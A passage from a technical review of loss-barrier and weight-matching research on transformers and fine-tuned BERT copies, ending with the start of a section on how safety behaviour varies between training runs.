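Each layer now receives a rotated vector, and the factor $G^\top$ in its input weights undoes the rotation. The layer then adds an already rotated update to the stream. All layers must use the same $G$ because they share one stream. In Pythia-1B, where $d$ is 2,048, $G$ has about 2.1 million independent angles.

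Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. These extra steps would break the symmetry, but folding them into the neighbouring weights leaves a plain RMSNorm without changing the output.

Attention has symmetries of its own. If the rows of $X$ are the normalised vectors of all the tokens, a layer with $h$ heads computes

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{Q,i} W_{K,i}^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\, W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

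The query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$ produce a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$ determine what each token contributes. The layer adds up its heads, each of size $d_h$, so their order makes no difference.

Inside each head, the query and key weights appear only as a product, as do the value and output weights. For any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$, the following changes cancel:

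$$W_Q \to W_Q M, \quad W_K \to W_K M^{-\top}, \qquad W_V \to W_V N, \quad W_O \to N^{-1} W_O$$

The simplest case is a head with a single query weight and a single key weight. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same product and so give the same scores. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so every score is 0 and the head attends equally to every token, and reordering the heads can't fix this.

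Many language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the query-key symmetry. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. This puts a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so $M$ cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that, apart from exceptional weights, the remaining matrices rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head of size 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value-output symmetry is unaffected.

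The restriction is milder in the Pythia models, which apply rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's coordinates (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The query-key symmetry also may not matter much in these models. When Li and Shen left it out of their matching for the 160-million-weight Pythia models, the barrier stayed at 0.18 nats, whereas leaving out the value-output symmetry raised it to 0.37.

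Tran and colleagues also showed that reordering attention heads alone does little to lower the loss barrier between two networks. They took six-layer transformers, gave the first attention layer new random weights, and retrained only that layer. Putting the heads of two such networks in the best order they could find left 62% to 91% of the original barrier. When they also aligned the weights inside each head, only 7% to 11% remained.

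### Learned matching

Weight matching can include all these symmetries. Learned matching instead uses the mixed network's loss to guide the search, like the third method in *Git Re-Basin*. Theus and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Start with the symmetry that weight matching finds.
2. Apply it to network B, which leaves B's outputs unchanged.
3. Draw a random $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6.
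4. Mix A with the transformed B at that $\lambda$.
5. Compute the mixed network's loss on a batch of training data.
6. Adjust the symmetry to lower that loss, then return to step 2.

An ordinary gradient step would turn a rotation into a matrix that isn't a rotation, so the researchers extend the workaround from *Git Re-Basin* to use the nearest rotation as well as the nearest permutation.

The method was tested on six-layer vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from four random seeds. It was also tested on two six-layer language models, built like GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and trained on a collection of books. The table gives the barriers on test data. The "reordering only" row is learned matching with the residual stream limited to permutations.

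| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 4.35 nats multiplies perplexity by about 77, and one of 0.41 multiplies it by 1.5. The GPT-2 models are therefore much closer to being connected, but a clear barrier remains. The vision transformers' value of 0.00 is the lowest possible, because the rise is zero at the endpoints by definition.

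When learned matching started from the weight matching solution, the barriers between the vision transformers vanished within one or two passes through the data, but without that start they remained after 15. Learned matching barely changed the order of the heads and feed-forward neurons, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

The choice of $\lambda$ also affected the result. Training only at the midpoint lowered the loss there but left it high on either side. Drawing $\lambda$ from the whole line left a high barrier near the middle, so Theus and colleagues chose the narrow range as a compromise.

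### Matching both endpoints

Li and Shen changed the method to adjust a separate symmetry for each network, A and B, to lower the loss of the mixture. In this version, called dual learned matching, the permutations from weight matching stay fixed, and $\lambda$ is drawn from the whole line between the networks.

They also avoid the repeated search for the nearest rotation by using a formula whose result is always a rotation:

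$$Q = (I + S)(I - S)^{-1}, \qquad S^\top = -S$$

In two dimensions, $S$ has one free parameter $t$, and $Q$ rotates by an angle of $2\arctan t$. Any value of $t$ gives a valid rotation, so ordinary gradient steps can optimize $t$.

For Pythia-1B, the loss barrier was 4.60 nats without matching and 4.75 after weight matching. Theus and colleagues' learned matching lowered it to 0.42. Li and Shen's improved one-sided version lowered it to 0.28, and matching both endpoints lowered it to 0.23.

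Surprisingly, moving both networks adds no freedom. If the search rotates A by $G_A$ and B by $G_B$, the mixed input weights are

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_A^\top W_A + \lambda\, G_B^\top W_B = G_A^\top\big[(1-\lambda)\,W_A + \lambda\, R^\top W_B\big], \qquad R = G_B G_A^\top$$

The expression in brackets is a one-sided mixture in which only B rotates, by $R$. The remaining factor $G_A^\top$ rotates the whole mixed network, which doesn't affect its outputs. Li and Shen prove the same for the other symmetries, so the one-sided method could also have achieved every barrier that dual matching achieves.

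The improvement from 0.28 to 0.23 must therefore come from a better search. This is direct evidence that learned matching can leave a higher barrier than necessary, and there is no reason to think dual matching found the lowest one either.

### Near-zero barriers and the text behind them

Li and Shen describe the barriers they found for medium-sized language models as near zero. Those barriers are measured relative to the original endpoints. The comparison is uneven because the search tuned the symmetries on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the test used held-out articles from the same collection. For models of up to 1.4 billion weights, the search used 16 passages of 512 tokens at each of 50,000 steps, or about 410 million tokens in total.

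This tuning can't improve the endpoints, because a symmetry never changes their outputs. But each choice of symmetries produces a different mixture, so the search can find symmetries whose mixtures happen to do well on Wikipedia. The rotations and the changes inside heads give the search about 15 million independent numbers to adjust in Pythia-1B, by a rough count from the model's dimensions.

This would explain why perplexity on the matched Pythia-1B path dips from 17.7 to 13.0 near the ends before rising to 22.3 at the midpoint. A fairer baseline would be networks that also benefited from the tuning, and the nearest available are the mixtures at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. Measured from their average loss, the rise is the 0.53 nats calculated earlier, not 0.23. Li and Shen do not report this figure. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all their language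 models, using the perplexities they list. The other columns give the barriers Li and Shen report, all in nats.

| Pair | Barrier, unmatched | Barrier, matched | Rise from λ = 0.1 and 0.9, matched (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 5.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
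| Pythia-1.4B | 5.91 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Matching makes a very large difference by either measure. But with the second baseline, loss rises by at least 0.45 nats for every pair, enough to multiply perplexity by about 1.6. The near-zero barriers depend on comparing tuned mixtures with untuned endpoints.

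The second baseline is imperfect because the mixture at $\lambda = 0.1$ already contains some of the other network, which could raise or lower its loss. Kiss and colleagues found small gains near the ends for image classifiers without such tuning. A cleaner test would tune the symmetries on the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and measure the barrier on held-out text from the same source.

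Li and Shen's vision transformers come close to that test, because the search used ImageNet photographs and both endpoints had already trained on ImageNet. They showed almost no gain near the ends. For the largest pair, accuracy was 85.8% at one end, 85.9% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 69.4% at its lowest point and 83.0% at the other end. The barrier was 0.66 nats, higher than for most of the language models. The lack of much gain near the ends fits the view that the dips in the language-model curves come mainly from adapting to Wikipedia.

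### What the mixed models can still do

Li and Shen also tested the mixed models on multiple-choice questions. SciQ contains science exam questions, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | SciQ | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-1B | 83.9 | 71.0 | 56.7 |
| Mixture, unmatched | 35.5 | 54.4 | 29.1 |
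| Mixture, one-sided learned matching | 64.8 | 56.0 | 36.6 |
| Mixture, both endpoints matched | 64.4 | 56.4 | 37.2 |
| Original Pythia-410M | 81.5 | 66.4 | 51.9 |

Matching recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by mixing the models on SciQ, but only 12% on PIQA, where random guessing would score 50%. Switching from one-sided to dual matching nearly halved the loss barrier on Wikipedia text, from 0.42 to 0.23 nats, but hardly changed the SciQ and PIQA scores.

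The midpoint between the two matched 1B models has a perplexity of 22.3 on Wikipedia text, the same as one of the original Pythia-410M models. But the midpoint answers only 64.4% of SciQ questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for the smaller model, so its Wikipedia loss alone makes it look much more capable than it is.

Li and Shen acknowledge that low barriers on WikiText don't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. They note that their search used relatively little text and no examples of these tasks, so a longer search on more varied data might preserve more of those abilities.

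### Different data as well as different runs

Most of these pairs differ in training data, so they can't isolate the effect of a new seed. In each Pythia pair, one model trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so Biderman and colleagues trained on it for about one and a half passes to match the other model's total of about 300 billion. The Hugging Face pair differs more, since one model trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages.

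The OLMo-7B models come closest to being two runs of the same recipe. *OLMo* (2024) describes runs on two clusters, one with AMD chips and the other with NVIDIA, with minor differences in batch size. By 2 trillion tokens, their benchmark results were nearly identical. Yet after matching, this pair has by far the highest barrier of all the language models. Li and Shen used fewer search steps for it than for the smaller models, but they used the same number for Pythia-6.9B, whose barrier fell to 0.18.

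One pair of models is not enough to determine why a barrier remains. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training all contribute. But the result shows that similar data and similar benchmark scores don't guarantee a low barrier, at least with the best search method now available.

### When matching uses no data

Tran and colleagues searched for connections between transformers without using data. Matching worked reliably when two networks differed only in a retrained first attention layer. When they trained whole networks from new random weights, they found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or on three large text collections, even after trying many head orders and seeds.

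Their algorithm aligned the heads and feed-forward neurons but did not rotate the residual stream. That may explain part of the pattern, because networks that share most of their layers already use the same coordinates for the stream. It can't explain all of it, since Li and Shen's weight matching included the rotation and still left barriers of several nats between Pythia models.

Tran and colleagues don't conclude that large transformers are unconnected, because a failed search doesn't rule out a better matching. So far, though, the low barriers found between large transformers have come from searches that used data to lower the loss along the path.

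### Whether the networks found similar solutions

For most of the pairs of networks they tested, Li and Shen found symmetries that make the loss on Wikipedia text rise only moderately between the two networks. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that "neural networks converge to functionally similar solutions" in a connected low-loss region. Similar functions could explain the result, but a search that can choose among millions of symmetries could also succeed for other reasons.

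An experiment with image classifiers demonstrates one of them. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, looked for neuron orders that keep two networks out of each other's way. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the networks' activity in one layer, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ their weights into the next. The method chooses the permutation $P$ that minimises the average over inputs of

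$$\|W_A P a_B\|^2 + \|W_B P^\top a_A\|^2$$

These two terms measure the interference that nearly vanishes by itself in very wide networks. Keeping this interference small lets one merged network run both computations side by side at smaller widths too. Averaging the weights of two VGG-11 classifiers of ordinary width with the new permutations gave 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7% for the originals and 80.4% for ordinary weight matching. The loss along the line between the networks was also low after the researchers corrected the averaged networks' confidence.

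The method even worked for networks that had learned different tasks. Ito and colleagues trained one wide ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 categories and another on the remaining five, using the same five output labels for both. They then added the matched weights instead of averaging them. The merged network scored 83.3% on images from all ten categories, against 79.5% for averaging the outputs of the two separate networks. The two networks had learned to distinguish different categories, so the merger's success can't mean that they had found the same solution.

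Learned matching favors any symmetry that lowers the loss, whether it aligns shared features or keeps separate ones from interfering. Li and Shen's experiments don't show which happened in the language models. Running the same search on two models trained on unrelated text, such as English prose and computer code, would help distinguish these cases, because a low barrier between them would be hard to attribute to a shared solution.

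Comparing the models' answers is a more direct test of whether they are functionally similar. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. But on SciQ and ARC-Easy, agreement between models from different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four options were equally popular, two models with that score would choose the same answer to about five questions in eight. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, then fell as the models learned more.

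Larger models may agree more often, if only because they get more answers right. The PolyPythias models are public and were trained on the same text with different seeds, so matching them would separate the effect of the seed from that of the data. Matching the original Pythia pairs cannot separate the two.

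## Testing whether connected networks behave the same way

Two networks can have no loss barrier between them and still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. In several experiments, connected networks resembled each other more than disconnected ones. But connectivity only loosely predicts similar behavior, so checking whether two networks behave alike requires comparing their outputs.

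### Two models with opposite answers and no barrier

Consider a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In the training data the inputs are always equal, and the right answer is their shared value. Model A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first input. Model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Both are always right, and so is every mixture of them. When both inputs equal $x$, the model at position $\lambda$ on the line outputs

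$$(1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x = x$$

The loss is therefore zero along the whole line. But if the inputs are 1 and −1, A outputs 1, B outputs −1, and the midpoint outputs 0.

Measuring the barrier on these unfamiliar inputs might not reveal the problem. Suppose the right answer is the first input and the loss is the squared error. On the input (1, −1), the mixture outputs $1 - 2\lambda$, so its loss is $4\lambda^2$. This loss rises from 0 at A to 4 at B but never goes above the straight line between those two values, so the weighted barrier is still zero. Comparing either the losses or the outputs of A and B would reveal the difference.

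The random starting weights determine which solution a run reaches. Because the two inputs are always equal, the gradient is the same for both weights, so training never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.4) ends at A, and one that starts at (−0.4, 0.6) ends at B. If both weights start near zero, the run ends near (0.5, 0.5). The same problem arises when two goals require the same actions throughout training.

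### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Their accuracy on held-out sentence pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of those sentence pairs.

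The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts such as lexical overlap, the word-overlap shortcut described earlier. That shortcut fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." The table shows accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs for which the right answer is no. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
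|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Every copy failed almost completely on the passives, but on the other types the seed made a very large difference that did not show up on the ordinary test.

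Juneja and colleagues checked whether this spread among the same 100 copies matched the basins they were in. They measured the convexity gap between every pair on ordinary MNLI sentences, then grouped the copies so that gaps were small within a group and large between groups. They did the same for 100 copies fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The diagnostic test for QQP was PAWS, which reorders the words of a question so that its meaning may change, and the test for CoLA was a set of sentences from different linguistics papers.

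| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary questions (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS, reordered questions (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 and the correlation both have a maximum of 1. The clearest result is for MNLI, where the clusters differed in strategy as well as quality. The 12 copies in the smaller cluster were mostly insensitive to word order. The 88 copies in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but also more prone to another shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence was a complete clause or phrase from the first.

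For CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one copy, which did better than the rest on sentences from other sources. For QQP, the clusters differed by only about one point on PAWS.

More fine-tuning did not merge the two QQP clusters. Copies near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster moved toward the larger one. Juneja and colleagues also searched for a reordering of neurons that would align the copies better, but the search left every neuron in place. This suggests that the clusters differ in more than neuron order, although the search may have missed a better match.

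### How well a basin predicts behaviour

Connectivity only partly predicts how accurate the MNLI copies are on HANS. Within the larger cluster, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, so many copies in the same basin behaved quite differently. The sizes, averages and spreads of the two clusters imply that cluster membership explains about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it describes sorting the copies by HANS accuracy and sorting them by connectivity as essentially equivalent.

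Copies near the boundary of their cluster also behaved a little more like those on the other side. Juneja and colleagues found an absolute correlation of 0.65 between HANS accuracy and a continuous measure of a copy's position within its cluster when they used 256 examples per pair, and a higher one with their usual 512. Position therefore explains at least 40% of the variance in HANS accuracy.

The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy, so they may partly reflect how good each copy is in general. On QQP, the gap between the cluster averages was seven standard deviations for ordinary questions but only 2.4 for PAWS. For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues point out that even the best of the 12 copies in the smaller cluster was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, compared with 1.0 on ordinary pairs, but that difference is modest. Plain distance between the weights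 also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy, so it isn't clear that the barriers matter most.

The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but formed no clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. Even for BERT, the clusters largely disappeared when the researchers trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. A barrier between two fine-tuned language models is therefore not sufficient evidence that they use different strategies.

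Larger models do not necessarily vary less between seeds. Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 copies each of BERT-base, the size used in the experiments above, and BERT-large to recognise paraphrases. After removing noise from the limited test set, he estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large, which is about 100 times the variance. He didn't measure barriers, so his experiment supports the finding that seeds matter but doesn't test whether basins correspond to strategies.

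### Networks that follow planted cues

Researchers had to infer each BERT copy's strategy from its mistakes. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training images, which let them test directly whether each network relied on it.

Their definition of a shared mechanism starts from the independent factors that produce an image, such as the shape of the object and the background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss. If $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ is the set of interventions to which a network with weights $\theta$ is invariant, two networks are mechanistically similar when

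$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_A) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_B)$$

The two models in the opening example have different mechanisms by this definition, because changing the second input affects only B. The definition is fairly coarse because it depends on which interventions the tester tries. It also uses only the average loss, so two networks could share every invariance and still make different predictions on individual images.

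In the main experiments, the planted cue was a small box in CIFAR-10 images, whose position depended on the image's category. Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on images with the box and others on images without it. They could connect the two kinds of network by a curved path of low loss but not a straight one, even after matching neurons.

They then took the networks trained with the box and fine-tuned them on clean images. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the fine-tuned networks and the originals on images with the box, and the fine-tuned networks still relied on it. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the networks stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted the category perfectly in the original training, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the images themselves,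 so they had to change to fit the clean data.

This suggests a way to remove a shortcut. Connectivity-based fine-tuning trains a network on a few clean images while creating a barrier, measured on images with the cue, between it and the original network. A second loss term, the invariance term, makes the network's average internal activity for each category similar with and without the cue. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks originally trained with the box in 60% of images.

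| Method | No box | Box in correct place | Box in random place | Different image, original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| Same, without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

The last column scores the network against the category that the box indicates. A network that ignores the box should score about 10% there and have roughly equal scores across the other three columns. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied on the box, even though its accuracy on clean images looked fine.

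These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers created the barrier and then observed a change in what the network used. But on CIFAR-10, most of the improvement remained without the barrier term, so the barrier was not the main cause there. The term mattered much more on CIFAR-100 with coloured boxes, where removing it cut accuracy with randomly chosen boxes from 36.4% to 17.5%.

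A barrier also doesn't ensure that the new mechanism is the desired one. On a third dataset, which joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing as the cue, the researchers left out the invariance term. The network scored 74.2% without the cue but only 40.4% with the correct cue, because it had learned to go against the cue.

### What the theory proves

Lubana and colleagues claim that if no straight low-loss line joins two trained networks, after allowing for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. This is equivalent to claiming that trained networks with the same mechanism can always be joined in this way. They say in the abstract that they demonstrate the claim, but in the body they state it as a conjecture and support it with experiments.

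Their theorem proves something close to the converse. It covers a network that averages $N$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$$

If two such networks fit the data perfectly and rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can connect them. The argument has three steps:

1. For the loss to stay at zero along the line, the output for each training example must stay the same. Averaging the weights averages the signals entering each neuron, and the ReLU of an average is lower than the average of the ReLUs if one signal is positive and the other negative. Each neuron must therefore be active for the same examples in both networks.
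2. A feature is more complex if a network has to separate more bands of values to read the label from it. Networks that use features of different complexity have neurons that are active for different shares of the examples.
3. Reordering the neurons doesn't change those shares, so it can't make the neurons match.

The earlier two-neuron swap illustrates the first step. Each neuron is active in one network exactly when it is inactive in the other, and the signals cancel at the midpoint.

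The theorem doesn't apply to features of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues concede that networks using two such features could be connected, but consider this unlikely in practice because training tends to learn all equally simple features together. That happens in the opening example when both weights start near zero, but not from every starting point.

Ainsworth and colleagues showed, with two networks they built by hand, that the conjecture can't hold for every network if neuron order is the only symmetry considered. Lubana and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that training is likely to find, and they argue that other symmetries, such as rescaling, matter little for those networks. This assumption is reasonable for the image classifiers they tested, but it doesn't carry over to transformers, where rotations of the residual stream can create large barriers between equivalent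 networks.

### Comparing individual answers

Counting disagreements avoids the problem of symmetries, because reordering neurons never changes an answer. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured the share of $N$ test images to which two classifiers gave different labels:

$$d(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(\theta_A, x_i) \neq f(\theta_B, x_i)\big]$$

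The bracket is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Less accurate networks can disagree on more images, so the researchers divided the share of images on which two networks disagree by the error rate. If two networks are each 90% accurate and disagree on 5% of images, the adjusted score is 0.5.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared networks trained from different random weights with networks sampled around a single trained one, for example by switching off random neurons or moving the weights in random directions. At similar accuracy, the separately trained networks disagreed more in their predictions. The difference was larger for harder image sets and more powerful networks. But the experiment doesn't show how much two networks trained into the same basin would disagree, because the sampled networks were variations of one trained network.

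*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two connected versions of a model that reaches each decision in a single pass. Both were fine-tuned from the same released weights on the same data, but with different seeds. The accuracy barrier along the line between them was only 0.7 percentage points, yet they disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The midpoint disagreed with one version on 4.2% of decisions and with the other on 4.7%.

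The midpoint's rates of disagreement with the two versions add up to 8.9 percentage points. Whenever the versions disagree with each other, the midpoint must differ from at least one of them, which accounts for 8.3 of those points. The midpoint can therefore have differed from both versions on at most 0.6% of decisions. Moving along the line gradually replaces one version's answers with the other's, so accuracy can stay nearly level while many individual answers change.

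A basin can also contain many different networks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined groups of networks that had split from a shared run late enough for their average to outperform them. One group had more than 300 copies of LeNet, and their weights varied in as many independent directions as that number of copies allows. The copies had therefore not converged on a single point, although some of these directions may not affect behaviour.

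### Comparing internal features

One explanation for a low barrier is that mixing the weights mixes the networks' internal signals in the same proportions. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that this is approximately true in almost all layers of linearly connected networks. If $h(\theta, x)$ is the activity in one layer for input $x$, then

$$h(\theta_\lambda, x) \approx (1-\lambda)\,h(\theta_A, x) + \lambda\,h(\theta_B, x)$$

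This relation doesn't require the two networks to have the same features. The opening example satisfies it exactly for every input, including those on which the models give opposite answers. The relation does explain why a midpoint's prediction would usually match that of one of its endpoints, since averaging two sets of scores tends to preserve the more confident network's prediction.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that their barrier-free copies differed in internal activity because they handled individual examples differently. Across all their ResNet pairs, connected or not, averaging the two copies' outputs improved accuracy more when their internal activity differed more, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes. Fine-tuned vision transformers did not show this pattern.

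Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to compare specific features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a meaning people can recognise, such as a reference to a city.

However, the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders from different seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a public language model. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared, although the model and data were the same. Finding that two separately trained language models appeared to share only 30% of their features by this method would therefore not be evidence that the models differed.

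The features that recur seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

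Even the unstable features may describe something real. Suppose part of a model's activity varies within a plane. One autoencoder could describe positions in it by north and east, and another by north-east and north-west. None of their features would match, but both would describe the same plane. Comparing whole sets of directions is therefore safer than matching features one by one. Any comparison of two models should also include a baseline of several autoencoders trained on each model.

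*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses an artificial task to show that differences in models' internal representations can matter later even if the models behave similarly at first. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, changing only the seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested them on angles involving cities from both groups.

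The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. The typical model answered 89% of new questions correctly when all the cities came from one group, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed generally had a much larger effect than the fine-tuning seed.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poorly performing models to imitate the internal representations of a good one. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When Yang and Park instead trained them to imitate the good model's outputs, their most likely next token matched its own 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but their accuracy on mixed questions stayed near 7%. Copying representations also helped weaker versions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when the representations came from the deeper layers. Two models with similar outputs may therefore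 respond differently to further training.

### What each combination allows one to infer

Whether two networks "behave the same way" depends on the inputs used to compare them. The table applies when someone has measured the barrier on ordinary data and compared the networks' answers on the inputs that matter.

| | Same behaviour on the inputs compared | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No barrier** | *Case:* a classifier trained with the planted box and its copy fine-tuned at a small learning rate, which both follow the box. *Inference:* the networks agree on the kinds of input tested. Other kinds still need testing. | *Case:* the models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give opposite answers when their inputs have opposite signs. *Inference:* the missing barrier doesn't outweigh the observed difference. Test results for one network don't carry over to the other. |
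| **Barrier** | *Case:* a network and a copy with two neurons swapped. *Inference:* the barrier is not evidence of different behaviour. A symmetry may remove it. | *Case:* BERT copies from the two MNLI clusters, which differ in how they handle word order. *Inference:* the networks differ, as their answers show. The barrier alone would not have established this. |

The barrier is most useful for choosing which networks to test, before anyone has compared their answers. A developer with dozens of fine-tuned copies could group them by convexity gap and test copies from each group, since copies from different groups may be more likely to use different strategies. The developer would still need to test several copies per group, because the BERT copies varied widely within one cluster. For safety-trained language models, the test has to include harmful requests, because ordinary text may not reveal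 differences in what the models refuse.

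## Measuring how safety behaviour varies between training runs

Two language models with the same pretraining data and safety training can still differ in which harmful requests they answer. The best evidence comes from 150 small models, where changing the pretraining run altered the pattern of failures far more than repeating the post-training did. Changing the data as well made little further difference.

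### How much ordinary language models vary

The PolyPythias models, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, give a baseline without safety training. Their accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but their individual answers agreed only moderately. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two of the fifty runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both models had 410 million weights, and their training loss had jumped suddenly. Statistics of their weights departed from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell, but reliably predicting the final result required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

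A developer would probably discard runs like these. Safety testers have more trouble with runs that look normal on every standard benchmark.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size by the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. For two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a context $c$, the difference is

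$$D_c(\theta, \theta') = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}$$

This measure is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Its average over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text went through four phases during training.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal for all tokens |
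| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Close to overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| 2,000 onward | Rises slowly in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

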